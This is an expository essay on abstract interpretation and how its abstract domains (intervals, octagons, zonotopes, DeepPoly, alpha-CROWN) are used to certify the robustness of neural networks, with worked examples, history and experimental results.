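# What abstract interpretation teaches about bounding the behaviour of neural networks

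## How static analysis bounds a program, and how a network becomes a program to analyse

Abstract interpretation is a theory of computing sound approximations of all the behaviours of a program at once. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed it in Grenoble in the 1970s. Its main use is static analysis, which derives facts about a program's executions from its text, without running it. Since 2018 researchers have also used the theory to prove that a neural network's output stays within given limits for every input in some infinite set.

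Programs and neural networks both have too many possible executions to check one by one, and a test covers only one input. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) considers an image of a handwritten 8 whose 84 brightest pixels can each grow brighter by a different amount. With pixels stored as 64-bit numbers, this gives more than 10^1154 images, too many to run a classifier on. For programs in general, Rice's theorem also implies that no algorithm can decide correctness for every program. The designer of a tool therefore has to give up full automation, generality, or completeness, which is the ability to prove every property that holds (Urban and Miné, 2021, *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*). Designers who use abstract interpretation give up completeness. Their analysers run unaided, always stop, and never certify a false property, but sometimes fail to prove a true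 one.

### Computing with sets

Such an analysis approximates the program's *collecting semantics*, which gives, for each point in the program, the set of all states that some execution can have there. If x starts as either 0 or 5, then after the assignment x := x + 1 the collecting semantics is the set {1, 6}. These sets are usually infinite or too large to store, so the analyst replaces them with members of an *abstract domain*, a family of sets simple enough to compute with. Cousot's introductory example in *Abstract Interpretation* is the domain of signs, whose elements are "<0", "=0", ">0", "≤0", "≠0", "≥0", one element for "any number" and one for "no number".

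Two maps connect sets of values and abstract elements. The *concretisation* γ maps an abstract element to the set of values it stands for. Over the integers, γ(>0) = {1, 2, 3, ...}. The *abstraction* α maps a set to an abstract element that encloses it. For example, α({1, 42}) = (>0). Applying α and then γ to {1, 42} gives all the positive integers, so the abstraction has lost precision.

In the classical theory the two maps form a *Galois connection*. Write a ⊑ b when the abstract element a is at least as precise as b. The condition is then that, for every set S and every abstract element a,

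α(S) ⊑ a if and only if S ⊆ γ(a).

For instance, {1, 42} lies inside γ(≥0), and ">0" ⊑ "≥0". Read from right to left, the condition means that α(S) is at least as precise as any other element enclosing S, so every set has a best abstraction. Not every domain satisfies this. A disc, for example, has no smallest enclosing polygon, because another corner can always be cut off. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that the domains now used for networks typically have no smallest enclosing element either. They therefore require only that α(S) cover every value in S, that is, S ⊆ γ(α(S)).

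An *abstract transformer* f# does to shapes what an operation f does to values. It is *sound* if, for every abstract element a,

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)),

where f applied to a set means the set of all results. For f(x) = x + 1 on intervals the obvious transformer, f#([l, u]) = [l + 1, u + 1], takes [0, 10] to [1, 11] and loses nothing. Subtraction on signs fares worse. A positive number minus a positive number can have any sign, so the transformer returns "any number", which is sound and useless. Given a Galois connection there is a recipe for the best transformer: concretise, apply f to the whole set, abstract the result. Cousot obtains the complete subtraction table for signs this way, one pair of signs at a time.

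Soundness also survives composition. If f# is sound for f and g# is sound for g, then

g(f(γ(a))) ⊆ g(γ(f#(a))) ⊆ γ(g#(f#(a))).

The first inclusion holds because f# is sound, and the second because g# is sound. An analyst who proves one small fact for each kind of instruction has therefore proved the analysis sound for sequences of those instructions of any length. The proof uses nothing about f and g, so it holds even if no person wrote them and no one understands them.

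When two branches of a program meet again, the analyser takes a *join*, an abstract element that encloses the possible values from both. If one branch leaves x in [0, 1] and the other leaves it in [4, 5], the join in the interval domain is [0, 5]. If the next instruction divides by x − 2, a sound analyser has to report a possible division by zero because the interval contains 2, although no execution can produce one. Such a report is called a *false alarm*.

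Loops call for one more notion. Take the program

```
j := 1
while j ≤ 10 do j := j + 1
```

and let X be the set of values that j can have when the test comes up. Then X has to satisfy X = {1} ∪ {j + 1 : j ∈ X and j ≤ 10}, with X on both sides. A solution is a *fixpoint*, a set that another pass through the loop leaves unchanged. There can be several (all the integers up to 11 also solve this equation), and the one that describes the executions is the smallest, {1, ..., 11}. The Cousots analysed this very loop in a report of September 1975, which Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2021), in *History of Abstract Interpretation*, regard as the birth of the subject. With intervals, and with a widening that pushed the growing upper bound to infinity so that the computation would stop, they obtained j ≥ 1 inside the loop and j ≥ 11 after it. The value after the loop is in fact exactly 11.

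### Origins

Radhia Cousot came up with the idea of using intervals. At a summer school in 1973, Edsger Dijkstra proved programs correct by inventing invariants, facts that hold every time execution reaches a given point. According to *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, she wanted to calculate them instead. The Cousots later found earlier work on program analysis by Gary Kildall, Michel Sintzoff and others, but none of those methods could handle intervals, and some contained errors, including Sintzoff's rule of signs. The Cousots also had a general proof that their analysis was correct with respect to a formal definition of program execution. Their paper that is usually cited as the foundation of abstract interpretation appeared in January 1977 at the Symposium on Principles of Programming Languages.

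The best-known industrial result is Astrée, an analyser for safety-critical C and C++ software, which according to Cousot scales to more than ten million lines of code. Urban and Miné report that it checks avionics programs of a few million lines for run-time errors with very few false alarms. It combines over 40 abstract domains, each designed for one aspect of embedded C code. This precision came from long adjustment to one family of programs written in a recognisable style, not from the general theory alone.

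### A network as a loop-free program

A feed-forward network passes a vector of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned vector of biases, and applies an activation function to every component. The most common activation function is the ReLU, max(x, 0). Every component of every layer is a neuron, and one can write each neuron as a program variable that receives a value exactly once. A small layer from Gehr and colleagues, with three inputs and two neurons, becomes

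```
z1 := x1 + 2*x3 - 1
z2 := x1 - x2
h1 := max(z1, 0)
h2 := max(z2, 0)
```

On the input (2, 3, 1) this program computes z1 = 3 and z2 = −1, so h1 = 3 and h2 = 0. A large image classifier of the same type uses the same kinds of operations. A convolutional layer, which slides a small filter across an image, is also a matrix multiplication. Each row of the matrix contains the filter's weights, with zeros elsewhere, so a 2 × 2 filter on a 4 × 4 image gives a matrix of 9 rows and 16 columns. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch of the image, chooses among cases according to which entry is largest.

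A ReLU also works like an if-statement, returning z when z ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. A network therefore has branches and joins like any program, and n ReLUs allow up to 2^n combinations of outcomes. Networks generally have no loops. A recurrent network applies the same layer again for each word of a sentence, but this is simpler than an ordinary loop because the length of the input fixes the number of repetitions before the run begins (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*).

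Any automatic tool that always stops must raise some false alarms when analysing programs in general. Because a feed-forward ReLU network has no loops, whether it satisfies a robustness property is decidable, and Rice's theorem does not apply. The problem is NP-complete, however, and all known exact methods can take time exponential in the number of neurons. Analysts therefore approximate these networks to save time, and could in principle remove the resulting false alarms with more computing.

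To say what one wants to prove, one writes two conditions. The *precondition* φ describes the inputs under consideration and the *postcondition* ψ describes the acceptable outputs; the network f satisfies the specification if f(x) satisfies ψ whenever x satisfies φ. Most of the literature concerns one kind of specification, *local robustness*. Fix a reference image c that the network assigns to class L, and a distance ε. Then

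- φ: |x_i − c_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i;
- ψ: y_L > y_j for every other class j, where y_j is the network's score for class j.

With ε = 0.1 and pixel values between 0 and 1, this covers every image in which each pixel differs from its value in c by at most 0.1. The analyser encloses these images in an abstract element, applies the transformers in turn, and checks that the smallest value of y_L − y_j over the final shape is above zero for each j. If it is, the network is locally robust at c. Otherwise, either a misclassified image exists or the shape was too large, and the analysis alone does not show which.

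### Where an interval analysis goes wrong

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to see how the shape gets too large. Let x range over [−1, 1] and take

```
h1 := max(x, 0)
h2 := max(x, 0)
y  := h1 - h2
```

The two hidden neurons always have the same value, so y is 0 for every input.

The analyser now runs the program on intervals. For h1, it maps the negative part of [−1, 1] to 0, keeps the part from 0 to 1, and joins the two into [0, 1]. The same computation gives h2 ∈ [0, 1]. The lower bound of a difference is the smallest value of the first term minus the largest of the second, and the upper bound is the largest of the first minus the smallest of the second, so y ∈ [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. This interval has width 2 even though y is constant, so the analysis fails to prove a postcondition such as |y| ≤ 0.5, which holds for every input.

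The interval [0, 1] is the exact range of both h1 and h2, and [−1, 1] is the exact range of the difference between two numbers that vary *independently* over [0, 1]. The error comes from treating h1 and h2 as independent. The pairs (h1, h2) that can occur form the diagonal of a square, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but two separate intervals represent the whole square, including the corner (1, 0), where the difference is 1. Albarghouthi uses a similar network, which adds x to −x, and gets [−1, 1] instead of 0 when x ranges over [0, 1]. A relational domain, which can express constraints between variables, recovers some or all of the lost precision.

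Trained networks seldom contain exact duplicate neurons, but all the neurons in a layer are functions of the same inputs, so their values are related in many weaker ways. The next layer adds and subtracts hundreds of these values, so the effect seen once in the toy example occurs at nearly every neuron in a real network.

### AI2, the first transfer to large networks

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella made one early attempt in a case study on a network with three hidden neurons. They replaced its activation functions with piecewise approximations over intervals and passed the result to a constraint solver. In 2018, Gehr and colleagues became the first to apply the whole framework to networks of practical size. Their analyser, AI2, works with any abstract domain that supports affine maps, joins, and intersection with a linear constraint. At each ReLU, it cuts the current shape where the neuron's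 coordinate is zero, sets that coordinate to 0 in the negative part, and joins the two parts. Soundness follows by the composition argument above.

The experiments tested boxes (one interval per neuron), zonotopes (centrally symmetric polytopes, which can record linear relations between neurons), and sets of up to 64 zonotopes. General polyhedra, widely used in program analysis since 1978, took several days on even the smallest networks. The networks classified MNIST digits and small CIFAR-10 photographs. The largest convolutional network had 53,000 neurons, and the largest fully connected one had 1,800, in nine layers of 200. Each property required the network's classification to stay the same when every pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ could take any value from its original up to 1. Ten images and six values of δ, from 0.001 to 0.085, gave 60 properties for each dataset.

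On the fully connected MNIST network with 1,800 neurons, boxes proved 11 of the 60 properties and zonotopes proved 43. A property with a sound proof must hold, so at least 32 of the 49 failures with boxes were false alarms, caused by lost relations like those in the toy example. On the convolutional MNIST network, boxes proved nothing for δ of 0.025 or more, while zonotopes proved 80% of the properties at both 0.025 and 0.045. The gap was narrower on CIFAR-10, where boxes proved 25 properties and zonotopes proved 35 on the network of the same shape.

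AI2's comparison with Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, drew attention. Reluplex is a complete verifier, meaning that it proves or refutes every property if given enough time. On a network of six layers of 200 neurons, Reluplex proved 3 of the 60 properties with an hour for each, while AI2 with sets of 64 zonotopes proved 57, each within minutes. On the largest fully connected network, Reluplex proved none, though it refuted some and returned counterexamples, which AI2 cannot do.

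Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to measure defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. For each image, they looked for the longest step along one attack direction over which they could prove that the class stayed the same. The average over 20 images was 0.026 for an undefended network, 0.031 and 0.042 for networks with two other defences, and 0.209 for one trained on multi-step attacks. Each proof covers only a line segment of inputs, which is much easier to prove safe than a whole neighbourhood of the image. The brightening ranges are similarly limited, since they leave all but the brightest pixels fixed.

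*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presented DeepZ, which uses approximations designed for neural networks, supports two more activation functions, and is sound for floating-point arithmetic. By 2025, abstract domains designed for neural networks could handle networks with up to a million neurons, or with more than 100 layers.

The need to build such domains raises the two questions that matter for the rest of the subject: which results of program analysis carry over to networks, and which of its assumptions fail. Soundness by composition carries over, because its proof makes no assumption about where the function came from. Classical domains suit programs with many loops, few nonlinear operations and variables that stand for something, such as an array index or a speed, whereas networks have few or no loops, a nonlinear operation at every neuron,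 and thousands of variables that nobody can interpret.

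## Choosing the shapes: intervals, octagons, zonotopes and polyhedra

An abstract domain determines which facts about the variables an analysis can record. Since the 1970s, program analysts have designed many relational domains, which, unlike intervals, can express relationships between variables. These domains differ in the kinds of constraint they allow and in how much memory and time they need.

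### The classical domains

Intervals need the least computation and memory of these domains, with two numbers per variable. Convex polyhedra, which Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs introduced in 1978, are among the most demanding. A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, each with any coefficients and any number of variables. Analysers usually store a list of its corners too, since some operations are easier on inequalities and others on corners. A cube in n dimensions has 2n faces but 2^n corners, so with 30 variables the list of corners has over a billion entries.

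In *The Octagon Abstract Domain*, Miné aimed for something between the two. One of his examples is a program that simulates a random walk of m steps and counts the visits to each position a in an array indexed from −m to m. To show that the program never writes outside the array, an analyser has to prove −m ≤ a ≤ m without knowing m. Intervals cannot express this constraint because m is a variable, but octagons can, and Miné's analysis finds the invariant automatically.

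An octagon is a set of constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c, and in two dimensions it has at most eight edges. The analyser stores the constants in a matrix with two rows and two columns for each variable, one for x and one for −x. Some constraints follow from others. For example, x − y ≤ 2 and y − z ≤ 3 imply x − z ≤ 5. Finding the tightest implied constraints is a shortest-path problem on a graph whose edge lengths are the constants, and Miné's algorithm solves it in cubic time. His earlier domain of *zones*, from *A New Numerical Abstract Domain Based on Difference-Bound Matrices*, also takes cubic time but allows only x − y ≤ c and bounds on single variables. It therefore cannot express the random-walk invariant's lower bound on a + m.

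Zonotopes work differently. A zonotope gives each variable a formula

x = a0 + a1·ε1 + ... + ar·εr,

where the a's are numbers and the *noise symbols* ε1, ..., εr range independently over [−1, 1]. Variables whose formulas share a noise symbol vary together. To add two variables or multiply one by a constant, the analyser does the same to their formulas, so it loses nothing on an affine map, that is, a weighted sum plus a constant. The range of x is a0 plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of the other coefficients.

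| Domain | What it records | Memory for n variables | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | l ≤ x ≤ u | linear | linear |
| Zones | x − y ≤ c, bounds on x | quadratic | cubic |
| Octagons | ±x ± y ≤ c | quadratic | cubic |
| Zonotopes | x = a0 + a1·ε1 + ... + ar·εr | n(r + 1) numbers | proportional to r for each term of an affine assignment |
| Polyhedra | a1·x1 + ... + an·xn ≤ b | exponential in the worst case | exponential in the worst case |

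### The same three assignments in four domains

Let x1 and x2 range over [−1, 1], and take

```
z1 := 2*x1 + x2
z2 := x1 - x2
y  := z1 - 2*z2
```

Substitution gives y = 3x2, so the exact range of y is [−3, 3].

With intervals, z1 lies in [−3, 3] and z2 in [−2, 2]. The last line then gives y ∈ [−3 − 4, 3 + 4] = [−7, 7].

The best octagon for z1 and z2 also bounds z1 + z2 (which equals 3x1) and z1 − z2 (which equals x1 + 2x2) to [−3, 3]. Since y = (z1 − z2) − z2, it is at most 3 + 2 = 5, and by symmetry y ∈ [−5, 5]. The octagon contains the point z1 = 1, z2 = −2, where y = 5. No input produces this point, because z2 = −2 requires x1 = −1 and x2 = 1, which give z1 = −1. Adding x1 and x2 to the octagon does not exclude the point. Even [−5, 5] requires the best transformer for each line. Miné's rules are exact for assignments such as x := y + c, but for longer expressions he suggests interval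 arithmetic, which gives [−7, 7] again.

A zonotope represents the inputs as x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2, so z1 = 2ε1 + ε2 and z2 = ε1 − ε2. In the last line the ε1 terms cancel, leaving y = 3ε2, which has the exact range. Polyhedra are also exact, because they can store the three assignments as equations.

In the plane of z1 and z2, the pairs that can occur fill a parallelogram of area 12, while the box has area 24 and the octagon 16. Two sides of the parallelogram lie on the lines z1 + z2 = ±3, which an octagon can have as edges. The octagon loses precision at the other two sides because it cannot have edges on the lines z1 − 2z2 = ±3, which are the lines that bound y.

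Coefficients of 1 and −1 suit loop counters and array indices, because programs mostly increase such variables by a constant and compare them with one another or with a length. A network's learned weights, however, are arbitrary decimals. In their 2025 monograph, Singh and colleagues conclude that octagons and zones are as imprecise as boxes on a network's affine assignments and require more computation. They conclude the same about a third domain, which allows any coefficients but only two variables per inequality. This domain could represent the parallelogram above exactly, but a neuron in a real network sums hundreds of others, and inequalities between pairs of variables cannot express such a sum.

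### Which domains are comparable

Every box is both an octagon and a zonotope, and all octagons and zonotopes are polyhedra. Neither octagons nor zonotopes include all of the other. A parallelogram is always a zonotope but need not be an octagon. The triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) is an octagon but not a zonotope, because zonotopes are symmetric about their centre.

A richer family of shapes does not guarantee tighter bounds. The monograph's running example is a network with x1 in [0, 0.6], x2 in [0.1, 0.7] and

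```
h1 := max(x1 + x2, 0)
h2 := max(x1 - x2, 0)
o0 := h1 + h2 + 0.5
o1 := 2*h1 - h2 - 1
```

Boxes give o0 ∈ [0.6, 2.3] and zonotopes give [0.56, 2.05]. The zonotope's upper bound is tighter, but its lower bound is looser, because the zonotope that encloses h2 extends down to −0.29 although a ReLU never returns a negative number. The task is to prove o0 > o1. Singh and colleagues do this with zonotopes, which give o0 − o1 a lower bound of 0.11. They report that boxes fail, but this is only because the check compares the separate intervals of o0 and o1. If we first simplify o0 − o1 to 1.5 − h1 + 2·h2, boxes give a lower bound of 1.5 − 1.3 + 0 = 0.2, which is the true minimum and tighter than the zonotope's bound.

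### Shapes without a best abstraction

A zonotope analysis can be less precise than a box analysis because it need not pick the best zonotope, and often no best one exists. Mastroeni and Pasqua, in *Domain Precision in Galois Connection-less Abstract Interpretation*, give two reasons a best abstraction may not exist. The enclosing shapes may keep getting smaller without end, as polygons around a disc do, or there may be several candidates, none of which lies inside another.

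Some sets have no smallest enclosing polyhedron, but this does little harm in ReLU networks. A ReLU network maps a bounded polyhedron of inputs to a finite union of polyhedra, and the convex hull of that union is the smallest polyhedron enclosing it. The difficulty is the size of the hull.

Even a set as simple as the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) has no smallest enclosing zonotope. The unit square and the parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1) are both zonotopes that enclose the triangle. A smallest enclosing zonotope would have to lie inside both, but their intersection is the triangle itself, which is not a zonotope. The same problem arises at every unstable ReLU, meaning one whose input interval contains both negative and positive values. Its graph over that interval consists of two line segments, whose convex hull is a triangle. An unstable ReLU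 therefore has no best zonotope transformer, and designers choose one by a rule of thumb, such as minimising the area.

Soundness still holds, since its definition uses only the concretisation, but monotonicity may fail. Mastroeni and Pasqua give the example of a domain of signs that has "≤0" and "≥0" but no element for exactly zero. If the analyst abstracts {0} to "≤0", {0, 1} must still go to "≥0", so the larger set's abstraction does not contain the smaller set's. Without monotonicity, shrinking the set of inputs can make a bound looser.

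### How program analysers made relational domains affordable

*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Mauborgne and colleagues, 2003) describes an early version of Astrée. Its developers built it for a single family of programs, C code that a tool generates from control engineers' block diagrams. This code runs in systems such as nuclear plants and fly-by-wire aircraft, and repeats one large loop at every clock tick. The main program had 132,000 lines and, counting array elements separately, over 21,000 variables. One octagon over all of them would need a matrix of about 1.8 billion entries.

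The team instead used many small octagons, each over a *pack* of variables. For each block of code between curly braces, the analyser makes a pack of the variables that occur in the block's linear assignments and tests. This gave 2,600 packs with four variables on average, so each matrix has about 64 entries, and the total amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the program. Larger packs did not improve precision. Only 400 of the packs helped, and the analyser lists them. Using only those packs cut the analysis time from 1 hour 40 minutes to 40 minutes, and the team suggests running the full analysis at night and using only the helpful packs the next day.

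Packing works here because programmers or code generators put related variables close together, and because proving the properties does not require exact invariants. In one code fragment, the exact invariant is Z + V < X, which an octagon cannot express because it relates three variables. Astrée replaces V by its interval and derives bounds on a difference of two variables, which is enough to rule out an overflow.

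Some false alarms called for new domains. The team started from a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm was false, and traced alarms back to their causes. In some cases a transformer or a widening was too coarse. In others the necessary invariant had a form that none of the existing domains could express. One such case was the digital filter, which is common in control software. At each tick it executes

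```
X' := a*X - b*Y + t
Y  := X
X  := X'
```

where t is a bounded input. Take a = 1, b = 0.5 and |t| ≤ 1. If X and Y both lie in [−M, M], interval arithmetic allows X' to reach 1.5M + 1, which is more than M. No finite interval is stable, and the analyser concludes that X can take any value. Blanchet and colleagues show that, apart from rounding, the inequality

X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k

remains true from one tick to the next whenever 0 < b < 1, a² < 4b and k ≥ (T/(1 − √b))², where T is the largest value of |t|. The inequality describes an ellipse. In this example k ≈ 11.7 is enough, and if the starting values lie inside the ellipse then |X| never exceeds about 4.83. The team made a domain of such ellipses, with a and b as parameters, and Astrée then applied it to every filter in the program, including filters that nobody had looked at.

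They also added a domain that relates numbers to Boolean flags. Together with the octagons, the ellipses and better transformers, it reduced the false alarms on the main program from 1,200 to 11, few enough for an engineer to check by hand, and to 3 on some versions. The invariant for the main loop, printed as text, filled more than 4.5 megabytes and included about 38,000 octagon constraints and 1,900 ellipses.

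Packs lose any relation between variables in different packs. For polyhedra, Gagandeep Singh, Markus Püschel and Martin Vechev found in 2017 that an analyser can often save as much computation without losing any relations. At each point in the program, their *online decomposition* puts two variables in the same block only if some chain of current constraints connects them. The polyhedron is then exactly the product of smaller polyhedra, one for each block. Splitting a 20-dimensional cube into five four-dimensional cubes, for example, reduces the number of corners from about a million to 80. The analyser merges blocks when an assignment relates their variables, so it saves less on programs that relate many variables to each other.

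### Why dense layers defeat packing

In the largest fully connected network that Gehr and colleagues analysed with AI2, a layer has 200 neurons, and the assignment for each neuron uses all 200 neurons of the layer before. Astrée's rule would therefore create a pack of 201 variables for each assignment. Online decomposition doesn't help either, because after one dense layer a chain of constraints connects every neuron to every other, leaving a single block. Convolutional layers are sparser, because each neuron depends only on a small patch of the image, but neighbouring patches usually overlap, so chains of constraints still connect the whole image.

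An analyst could still group the neurons into packs of four, but the next layer would then add up the contributions of 50 packs as though each varied independently, and the analysis would miss every cancellation between packs. The analyst can guess from the text of a C program which variables belong together, but a weight matrix gives few clues beyond the sizes of the weights.

General polyhedra without decomposition are too slow to be practical at this scale, as AI2's runs of several days on the smallest networks had already indicated. That left zonotopes as the only classical relational domain that is exact on affine layers and needs little computation.

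### Domains designed for networks

DeepZ uses zonotopes, as AI2 does, but handles ReLUs differently. AI2 works through the neurons one at a time, cutting the whole shape in two and joining the parts. DeepZ scales and shifts the formula for the neuron's input, then adds one new noise symbol to cover the error. This step depends only on that formula, so DeepZ can process all the neurons in a layer at the same time. The formulas grow by one symbol for each unstable neuron.

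*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) also replaced the zonotopes. Its domain, DeepPoly, stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron x_i as linear expressions in earlier neurons, and another lower and upper bound as plain numbers. For an affine assignment, both linear expressions equal the assignment itself, so no precision is lost. For an unstable ReLU, they are two straight lines, one below the graph and one above. CROWN (Huan Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses the same kind of linear bounds.

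To get numerical bounds for a neuron, DeepPoly uses *back-substitution*. Take x1 and x2 in [−1, 1] and

```
x3 := x1 + x2
x4 := x1 - x2
x5 := max(x3, 0)
x6 := max(x4, 0)
x7 := x5 + x6
```

Both x3 and x4 lie in [−2, 2], and DeepPoly records 0 ≤ x5 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1 and 0 ≤ x6 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 1. With the intervals alone, x7 could be as large as 2 + 2 = 4. Back-substitution replaces each neuron by its upper expression until only inputs are left:

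x7 = x5 + x6 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The bound improves because x2 cancels. The true maximum is 2, and the remaining error comes from the two ReLUs. If a neuron has a negative coefficient, an upper bound on the sum must use the neuron's lower expression instead. In the earlier example, which has no ReLU, back-substitution turns z1 − 2z2 into 3x2, and the bound is exact.

The analyser treats the final check the same way. The full example in the DeepPoly paper has one more layer and two outputs, with intervals [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. These overlap, so the intervals alone don't show which output is larger. Back-substitution on the first output minus the second gives [1, 4], which proves that the first is always larger.

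The triangle around an unstable ReLU has two lower edges, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, and DeepPoly keeps only one of them. If it kept both, back-substitution through a sum of p such neurons with positive coefficients would give 2^p possible lower bounds, because each neuron could be replaced by either lower expression. *Star sets*, another domain from this period, keep the whole triangle and obtain bounds by linear programming, with up to two linear programs per ReLU. According to the monograph, they are more expressive than boxes, zonotopes and DeepPoly, but they also require more computation.

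Back-substitution for one neuron takes time proportional to n²L, where n is the size of the widest layer and L is the number of layers. A network has at most nL neurons, so the whole network takes time proportional to n³L². For AI2's network of nine layers of 200 neurons, this is about 360,000 multiplications for each of the 1,800 neurons, or about 650 million in total, which is a small computation for a modern processor. For larger networks, the user can stop the substitution after a few layers and insert the stored intervals there, but this loses some precision.

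Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly with AI2, DeepZ and Fast-Lin, a method based on linear approximations that Lily Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018. The test network classified MNIST digits and had 610 hidden neurons, and the limit on how much each pixel could change ranged from 0.005 to 0.03. DeepPoly proved the most properties and was the fastest, while AI2 proved the fewest and was the slowest. All four tools ran on a single thread, which if anything favoured AI2, the only one that is hard to run in parallel. DeepZ and Fast-Lin proved exactly the same properties because they are equally precise on such networks, despite working quite differently. DeepPoly also ran on a convolutional network with 88,500 hidden neurons.

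AI2 and DeepZ both use zonotopes, and the gap between them comes entirely from the abstract transformer each uses for one operation. In the monograph, DeepPoly's shapes and zonotopes are incomparable as families, and DeepPoly's advantage over DeepZ is empirical rather than proven.

### What carried over from program analysis

Neural network verifiers still use some of the domains developed for program analysis. Many run a box analysis first to settle the easy properties, and some use zonotopes, which came from the analysis of numerical programs. But octagons, packing and general polyhedra, which took up much of the effort in program analysis, have been of little direct use for networks.

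Astrée's method of designing domains carried over better. Its domains were built to handle the operations and invariants that are most common in one family of programs. DeepPoly applies the same method to neural networks, where nearly all the arithmetic is affine and the nonlinear operations come from a short list. It is exact on affine maps but loses precision at each unstable ReLU. Later domains are also fitted to particular operations. Transformers, the networks behind language models, multiply pairs of neurons and use the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. *Multi-norm zonotopes* have special rules for both operations. *Tropical polyhedra* are exact on ReLUs but lose precision on affine layers, the opposite of DeepPoly.

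Blanchet and colleagues refined their analyser one alarm at a time. They could trace an alarm to a dozen lines of code, recognise a filter, and look up the mathematics of filters. This method did not carry over to neural networks in the same form, because a failed proof there usually results from small losses of precision at many neurons, none of which implements anything an engineer would recognise, such as a filter. A designer can still improve the treatment of ReLUs in general.

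Octagons returned in another role in 2023, when Stanley Bak and colleagues introduced *octatopes*, which put octagon constraints on the noise symbols of a zonotope instead of on the neurons. Affine layers stay exact because the noise symbols can be multiplied by weights of any size. The constraints also keep their simple form, which makes the linear programs quicker to solve than those of star sets.

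## Bounding one activation function, and several at once

Zonotopes and DeepPoly's linear expressions lose no precision on an affine layer, so an analysis that uses them loses precision only at the activation functions. A ReLU causes no loss if its input interval [l, u] lies entirely on one side of zero, because it then returns either its input or 0 across the whole interval. The loss comes from unstable neurons, where l < 0 < u.

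### The triangle and its substitutes

Over [l, u], the graph of y = max(x, 0) runs along the axis from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then up the diagonal to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains it is the triangle with these three points as corners. Two of its edges lie on the lines y = 0 and y = x. The third joins (l, 0) to (u, u) and has slope u/(u − l), so the triangle is the set of points with

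y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

Its area is −l·u/2. On the interval [−1, 3] the upper edge is y = 0.75x + 0.75 and the area is 1.5.

A zonotope cannot represent the triangle, so DeepZ encloses the graph in a band between two parallel lines. For a slope λ between 0 and 1, the band has to cover every value of max(x, 0) − λx. This difference is 0 at x = 0, −λl at x = l and (1 − λ)u at x = u. The band is thinnest when the last two values are equal, which gives λ = u/(u − l). Its edges are then y = λx and y = λx + μ, with μ = −l·u/(u − l). DeepZ multiplies the formula for x by λ and adds μ/2 + (μ/2)·ε, where ε is a new noise symbol. The band's area is −l·u, twice that of the triangle. Fast-Lin uses the same two lines, which is why the two tools are equally precise.

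DeepPoly keeps the upper edge of the triangle and one of the two lower edges. The resulting region has area u(u − l)/2 with y ≥ 0 and −l(u − l)/2 with y ≥ x. Singh and colleagues choose the lower edge that gives the smaller area, so DeepPoly uses y ≥ 0 when u ≤ −l and y ≥ x otherwise.

| Enclosure on [−1, 3] | Lower bound on y | Upper bound on y | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0 and x | 0.75x + 0.75 | 1.5 |
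| DeepPoly with y ≥ x (chosen) | x | 0.75x + 0.75 | 2 |
| DeepZ's band | 0.75x | 0.75x + 0.75 | 3 |
| DeepPoly with y ≥ 0 (rejected) | 0 | 0.75x + 0.75 | 6 |
| Box | 0 | 3 | 12 |

Smooth activation functions need a different argument. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1 and is steepest at 0. On an interval that contains 0, its slope is therefore smallest at one of the endpoints. DeepPoly's lower bound is the line with this smallest slope through the left endpoint of the graph, and its upper bound is the parallel line through the right endpoint. On [−2, 2] the slope is about 0.105. At x = 0, where the sigmoid equals 0.5, the bounds are 0.33 and 0.67.

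### Choosing slopes for the question being asked

The area measures how much an enclosure adds at one neuron, but a verifier must bound the output of the whole network. Take y = max(x, 0) with x in [−1, 3] again. For a lower bound on y itself, the rejected inequality y ≥ 0 gives 0, which is exact, while the chosen one, y ≥ x, gives −1. If a later layer computes y − x, then y ≥ x gives the exact lower bound, 0, and y ≥ 0 gives −3. For y − 0.5x, whose minimum is also 0, neither inequality gives the exact bound, since y ≥ 0 gives −1.5 and y ≥ x gives −0.5.

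In the last case, a line between the two gives the exact bound. The inequality y ≥ αx holds for every α from 0 to 1, since αx ≤ 0 when x is negative and αx ≤ x when x is positive. Setting α = 0.5 gives y − 0.5x ≥ 0. In the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues had already proved that every such α is sound, but their tool used only 0 and 1.

α-CROWN, which Kaidi Xu and colleagues published in 2021, searches for good values of α. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, describe it in three steps. The verifier computes an interval for the input of each ReLU. It then replaces each unstable ReLU by linear bounds, with a separate α for each neuron. Finally it substitutes backwards to the network's inputs, which yields a lower bound on the quantity of interest, such as the difference between two class scores. This bound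 is a function of all the α's, and the verifier can compute its gradient just as a training program computes the gradient of a loss. In the example above, the bound on y − 0.5x is 3(α − 0.5) as long as α is below 0.5, so the gradient is 3 and the search increases α.

Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best slopes, but every setting of the α's between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the user can stop the search at any time and keep the best bound so far. Each step requires another backward pass.

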